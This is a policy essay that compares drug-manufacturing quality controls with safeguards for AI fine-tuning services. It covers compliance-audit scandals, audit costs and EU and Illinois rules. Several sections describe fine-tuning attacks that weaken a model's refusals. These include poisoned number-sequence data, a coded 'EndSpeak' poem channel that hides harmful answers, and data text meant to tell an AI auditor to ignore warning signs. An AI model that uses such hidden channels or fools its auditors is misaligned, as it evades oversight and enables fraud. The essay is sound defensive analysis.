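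Both sides agree that Delve used templates, so similar wording proves little. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance services, repeats the accusers' claim that 493 of 494 reports shared the same text. Standard descriptions of standard controls could explain much of that. It matters more whether anyone tested the controls before writing that they worked. According to Delve, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test anything. This is harmless if the draft only describes the customer's systems, but not if it already contains test results.

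The auditors' dated working papers could help settle the question, especially if investigators compared them with computer logs, as they would for a suspect stability test. The leaked evidence could be genuine even if it was stolen. Delve's changes suggest that its earlier process had weaknesses, but they do not prove fraud. Inc. reports that Delve clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to competitors while the question was still open.

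TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reports that LiteLLM had used Delve for its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications and still displayed both on its website the day after the attack. Dholakia then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek new certifications through Vanta, another compliance company, with independent auditors. These reports connect Delve to LiteLLM, not to Mercor.

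A better audit might not have prevented the attack, because SOC 2 auditors test a sample of controls and do not inspect every piece of software a company uses. A careful auditor could still have questioned LiteLLM's unpinned scanner and the permanent publishing credentials it kept in its release system. Like the copied drug certificates, the badges on LiteLLM's website gave buyers no information about the particular file they were downloading.

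Accountants were worried about quick audits before the Delve allegations. In February, Journal of Accountancy (2026) published warnings that high-volume SOC work could reduce quality and objectivity. Carl Mayes, an AICPA official, later said that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" instead of using their own judgment, according to Journal of Accountancy. CertPro reports that AICPA's oversight of how accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work was set to expand from June 2026. This may catch careless auditors, but companies would still choose and pay their own auditors, and they usually want a clean report quickly.

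### Little public evidence about bad labels

There is much less public evidence about poor or fraudulent labelling than about leaks. Reporters can open leaked files, and hackers can advertise them. If a careless grader makes a model slightly worse, the AI company may never trace the fault to the vendor, and if it does, it has little reason to publicize it. The lack of well-documented cases therefore doesn't show that bad labels are rare.

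Mercor also faces an allegation, reported by Bindley, that training data produced through the company used other people's material. Mercor denies it. To settle the question, a buyer would need records of who wrote each example and which sources they used. A SOC 2 report would not be enough.

AI companies also publish little about how they test the data they buy or when they would reject it. A drug maker's quality agreement is usually confidential too, but anyone can read the GMP rules that apply to it. No comparable public rules set a minimum standard for training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or OpenAI checked Mercor's work carefully before the breach.

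## Which drug controls carry over to fine-tuning services

Even without binding rules like GMP, a fine-tuning service could adopt an equivalent of eight drug controls.

| Control | Equivalent in fine-tuning | Who does it now | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Check a customer's identity and purpose, and a vendor's working methods | OpenAI and Anthropic check some customers' identity | Weak alone: McKesson knew who ran the suspect pharmacy, and Baxter's audit did not stop contaminated heparin |
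| Written division of duties | A contract on who tests for what and who can stop a job | Providers have standard terms, which mainly limit their liability | Useful, but Emergent's customers signed contracts and went ahead despite bad audits |
| Independent check of incoming data | The provider screens files, and a buyer redoes part of a vendor's work | OpenAI and Microsoft screen files; little is public about vendors' data | Strong support from the diethylene glycol poisonings, though harmful data can look innocent |
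| Holding the product until release | No use or download until the model passes | OpenAI and Microsoft; Tinker's terms do not require it | Tests stopped Emergent's contaminated vaccine but missed the heparin contaminant |
| Independent release authority | Staff outside sales who can block a model | Mostly software with fixed limits | Support from McKesson's raised thresholds |
| Change control | Retest after changes to the base model, training software or safety test | Partial, such as pinned software versions at LiteLLM | Support from valsartan and the LiteLLM attack |
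| Retained copies | Keep datasets, models, test scores and logs | Microsoft keeps only the verdict of its safety evaluation | Strong support from heparin and valsartan |
| Recall | Switch off a hosted model and notify anyone who downloaded one | Hosted services can switch models off | Easier than a drug recall if the model is hosted, nearly impossible after a download |

The data check, the hold before release, change control, and retained copies carry over best. Qualification and contracts are less effective by themselves, but they make the other controls harder to evade.

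### Before training

An identity check reveals little about a customer's intent, but a provider needs one to make audits worth running, because it can limit how often a fraudster tries. Egler and colleagues' auditor caught 56.2% of harmful models when it used all its tools, so a fraudster with one attempt would succeed about 44% of the time. If he could open new accounts and try three times, at least one harmful model would get through 82% of the time, assuming the audits were independent.

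Dividing duties in writing is easy. The insurer's contract could make the insurer responsible for testing whether the letters are accurate and the provider responsible for testing refusals in English and Spanish, and it could name who can stop the job. But a fine-tuning contract mostly contains whatever the stronger party will accept, whereas a drug contract rests on duties that neither party can sign away.

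The syrup poisonings are the best evidence for checking incoming material independently, but the comparison is weakest there in one respect. A syrup maker tests for a known poison, while a harmful dataset may have no harmful line to find. One that Egler and colleagues used contained only number sequences written by a misaligned model, and training on them can pass on the misbehaviour. The auditor detected this attack least often of the eight. A record of which model or person wrote the data would help more here than reading it, much as FDA wants syrup makers to know who originally made an ingredient.

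Unlike a drum of glycerin, training data can include text meant to influence an AI auditor, such as a statement that the dataset is harmless and that the auditor should ignore any contrary signs. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try this.

### The release decision

Holding a model until it passes is much easier than holding a drug, because the model doesn't expire and an automated test may take only minutes or hours. The main burden falls on honest customers whose models are failed by mistake and who then have to wait for a person to review them.

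It is harder to settle who should make the decision. Software can apply a fixed limit regardless of sales targets, but people set that limit and grant exceptions, and they should not report to the sales team.

A provider with 10,000 jobs a month can't have a person sign for each one, since even six minutes per job would take 1,000 hours a month. It could name one person to approve the test, its limits and every exception, and let software approve the jobs that pass. The EU's Qualified Person already delegates most of the underlying checks similarly. This person would also need the power to suspend the service, because Emergent's plant kept running even though its quality unit could reject batches.

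### Changes, records and withdrawal

Huahai approved a new solvent without working out what it might produce. A provider takes a similar risk when it updates its training software or replaces a base model. As a safeguard, the provider could rerun a set of reference jobs after every significant change. Twenty jobs at $120 each would cost $2,400. If refusals weakened in most of them by more than the usual variation between runs, the provider's own change would be the likely cause. The provider would not need every customer's approval before making a change, since waiting for approval could delay urgent repairs.

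Retained copies are in one way more valuable for models than for drugs, because the provider can retest every model it has delivered, while a drug maker can retest only its reserve samples and not the bottles it has sold. At $1 an audit, rechecking a month's 10,000 models with a better auditor would cost $10,000.

Privacy limits this. The insurer could keep its letters while the provider stores only a hash of the file. But the auditor does poorly without the data, so the provider would need the insurer's cooperation to audit the job again, and a fraudulent customer would be unlikely to hand over the file.

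Baxter had to delay part of its heparin recall because hospitals had too few alternatives. A provider that withdraws hosted models would face that problem only with a base model that thousands of customers depended on.

### Faults that appear only on particular inputs

Random sampling works for syrup because the laboratory can draw bottles from the batch that patients will use. A safety tester cannot sample the requests a fine-tuned model will receive in the future, so the tester has to write test requests, and an attacker may later write very different ones.

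One of Egler and colleagues' models had learned a code called EndSpeak, in which the last words of a poem's lines form a message. The auditor studied the training data, wrote a poem that asked how to steal credit card numbers, and received a poem that decoded to a list of methods. A tester who sent a million ordinary requests would probably never have written such a poem, so the sampling formula gives no useful estimate of the chance of finding this fault.

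Sampling still works for faults that affect many requests. If fine-tuning on claims letters makes the insurer's model comply with a fifth of harmful requests, a test of 100 harmful requests will almost certainly reveal it. Ordinary release tests are therefore suitable for finding accidental damage, but an auditor needs to read the fine-tuning data to look for deliberate attacks.

Unlike a laboratory sample, data is not used up by being examined, so an auditor can check all of it. In another attack, only 1% of the training examples were harmful, so an auditor who read 20 at random would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A summary of the whole dataset led Egler and colleagues' auditor to the harmful examples.

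### No agreed specification, and a new product each time

The limit for diethylene glycol in glycerin is 0.10%, regardless of who buys it. No comparable limit exists for a model's refusals, and a single limit would not suit every customer. A security company may legitimately want a model that writes attack code, while an insurer would not.

A provider could avoid part of this problem by always comparing each fine-tuned model with the original base model. It might require that the rate of harmful answers rise by no more than 2 percentage points. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a customer could fine-tune a model ten times and raise the rate by 20 points without breaking the limit.

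A drug plant may make the same syrup a hundred times, so a record of good batches is evidence about the next one. The insurer's good model is little evidence about the next customer's. The provider's software and tests are the same for every job, though, so it can validate those. It could test its auditor by planting harmful jobs among the real ones, just as a heparin laboratory can check its method by adding the known contaminant to a sample. If it planted 100 and the auditor caught 20, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

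### A monthly budget

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month at $120 each, earning $1.2 million in revenue, and ten of the jobs are harmful. An AI auditor that reads the data and queries the models costs $1 per job, or $10,000. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless jobs, about 100, and staff spend two hours on each at $100 an hour, for another $20,000. The total is $30,000, or 2.5% of revenue, and the auditor catches about 2 of the 10 harmful jobs.

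Most of these numbers are guesses, and some matter much more than others. Each row below changes only the assumption named.

| Change | Monthly cost | Share of revenue | Harmful jobs caught | Cost per job caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 2.5% | 2 of 10 | $15,000 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | $12,000 | 1% | 2 of 10 | $6,000 |
| False positive rate of 5% | $110,000 | 9.2% | 2 of 10 | $55,000 |
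| Reviews take 30 minutes | $15,000 | 1.3% | 2 of 10 | $7,500 |
| Average job costs $12 | $30,000 | 25% | 2 of 10 | $15,000 |
| 1 harmful job a month | $30,000 | 2.5% | 1 every 5 months | $150,000 |
| 100 harmful jobs a month | $30,000 | 2.5% | 20 of 100 | $1,500 |
| $5 audit that catches 56% | $70,000 | 5.8% | 5.6 of 10 | $12,500 |

The $5 in the last row is an assumed price for an audit with all the tools. Even at that price, the better auditor would cost less per harmful job caught. A provider might also have trouble using its strongest model as the auditor. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 because safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 made it refuse to work with coded messages and some dangerous subjects.

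The unknown share of harmful jobs has the largest effect. At $15,000 per harmful job caught, the audits are worthwhile if the average harmful job does more damage than that. A working fraud model could easily do so, but many harmful jobs may come from curious people who never use the resulting model.

The budget also leaves out the profit lost when honest customers give up. If 10 of the 100 wrongly flagged customers left and each would have brought in $1,000 of profit, the monthly cost would rise by a third. A customer who submits many harmful jobs is easier to catch. With a 20.3% detection rate and independent audits, the chance of catching at least one of five harmful jobs is 68%.

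For a provider with jobs of this size, 2.5% of revenue seems affordable. A service that mainly sells very small jobs would do better to run a cheap check on each job and audit only the suspicious ones.

### Do open-weight models make the checks pointless?

A fraudster whom a provider turns away can download an open-weight model and train it on rented hardware. If that happens, the provider has spent money on screening that moved the harm elsewhere and inconvenienced honest customers.

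The objection is strong for deliberate misuse where an open model works just as well, such as writing phishing emails. Suppose four out of five fraudsters caught by the auditor then train an equally good open model. The audits would prevent only 0.4 harmful models a month instead of 2, at a cost of $75,000 per model prevented. The audits prevent more if the provider's model is much better at the task or the fraudster lacks the skill to train an open model alone.

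The argument based on open-weight models is much weaker for accidents. The insurer does not want to evade a test and would want to know if its model had stopped refusing harmful requests. If even 5% of the honest jobs in the budget badly weakened refusals, that would be about 500 models a month, far more than the 10 from harmful jobs. Buyers likewise want to find bad data from vendors. Open-weight models are therefore a good reason to spend less on vetting customers and more on testing models.

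Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, favour placing legal duties on the original developer, which could include customer checks, monitoring and limits on modification. They accept that many such duties would be impractical for open models, and warn that developers might respond by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' chat logs for long periods.

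### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" concern the approval of new products, not the manufacturing rules behind the eight controls. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator uses required tests to decide whether a company may proceed. A new drug goes through approval once, but a factory must follow GMP for every batch.

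The main argument for approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. *What Does the FDA Do?*, from the policy research group AI Now Institute, contrasts this with enforcement after the fact, which often comes too late to repair the harm. It also points out that a regulator can demand more evidence for riskier uses. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

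The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looks to the FDA's oversight of the life sciences for ways to govern foundation models, the general models that companies later adapt. According to the institute's summary of the paper, that oversight includes approving a developer's test protocol. Agreeing on an AI test protocol beforehand would make it harder for a company to run several tests and report the most flattering one.

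Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet. A drug regulator can identify the molecule and the company, and can confirm that a trial took place. It also knows many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can measure them in large samples. AI regulators lack a comparable list of harms, and it is unclear whether anyone can assign probabilities to them. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because each modification can change the risk, so it is hard to tell when a model has become a new product.

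Enforcement also takes many people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and AI developers face far less scrutiny. Even FDA has trouble getting companies to complete follow-up studies. Companies had to run 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI. The American drug law of 1906 let the government act only against products already on sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Testing methods improved alongside the law, and the same could happen with AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval and recommends that governments consider it seriously, but it too recommends preparatory steps first. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a slow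 approach is risky because the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

Government approval of each fine-tuned model looks impractical. If a single provider ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and each took one working day to review, the regulator would need about 500 reviewers. The need for future approvals gives drug companies a reason to behave well, but it did not keep Ranbaxy honest, and it would not deter a fraudster who wants only one model.

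Experts convened by the AI Now Institute (2024) thought FDA's approach suits AI best when applied to a particular use, where someone can check whether the product works. That favours testing the insurer's letter-writing model as well as the base model, though the insurer or its provider would have to do most of the work. Those tests should cover whether the model does its job as well as what it refuses. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has focused on risk and neglected whether systems work.

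Record-keeping is a more modest proposal, and the drug cases support it better. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* argues that requiring documentation would by itself greatly improve accountability. Old charts exposed Huahai's mistake, and a comparison of raw data with company reports exposed Ranbaxy's fabrications. Keeping records would cost providers far less than approval, but inspectors would have to check the records against computer logs because companies could otherwise falsify them.

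### The EU's one-third rule

EU law calls the company legally responsible for a general-purpose AI model its "provider", which can be a different company from the one that runs the fine-tuning service. In its guidelines on these models, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

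Companies that don't know that figure and can't estimate it use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. For other models, they use a third of 10²³.

The insurer is far below the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the amount of data. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the insurer trains three times on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, the insurer uses 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original amount. It would need over 300,000 times as much data to reach the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

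This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues needed only 10 examples to weaken them. The Commission's underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk, and the compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification differently.

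Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original developer, according to Orrick's law firm analysis, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). An exception may apply if another company sells the modified model under its own name. Leaving responsibility with the original developer is reasonable if OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for the insurer and keeps the weights, since OpenAI can test the model and switch it off. It makes less sense when Amazon fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen for a customer, because Alibaba may never hear of the job. The Commission treats control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding who made a modification, and intends to judge such cases individually.

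Williams and colleagues suggest a rule that fits harmful fine-tuning better. If the original model is already regulated, a company that knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think its changes were dangerous, would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. This would cover the 10-example attack, though a fraudster would probably not register. An insurer that unknowingly weakened a model's refusals would not have to register unless it had learned of the change from a test.

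A company that does cross the EU threshold must document only its modification and the new data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply too. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model recalled from the market, whereas FDA cannot force a drug maker to recall a drug. So far the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

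### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

Illinois has gone further than other American states on outside checks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer meets its legal duties and how good its internal controls are. Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

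The details below come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed law may differ in places. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning it does. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

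These terms address some weaknesses in the vendors' security audits. A named person signs, as in European batch release, and outsiders can read at least part of the report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

The audit would cover the developer's compliance with its own published framework for catastrophic risks, so it would not replace a release test. The bill defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that helps with ordinary insurance fraud is far below that level. Developers also write these frameworks themselves, whereas drug inspectors check factories against rules set by others.

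The bill requires the auditor's report to describe any material failures to comply and recommend improvements (DLA Piper, 2026), but its audit provisions do not require the developer to stop offering a model while it fixes those failures. Emergent received reports of this kind for ten months. A developer that wanted the audits to cover fine-tuning could promise in its framework to test every customized model and to suspend the service if the tests stopped working. The auditor would then have to check whether the developer had kept that promise.
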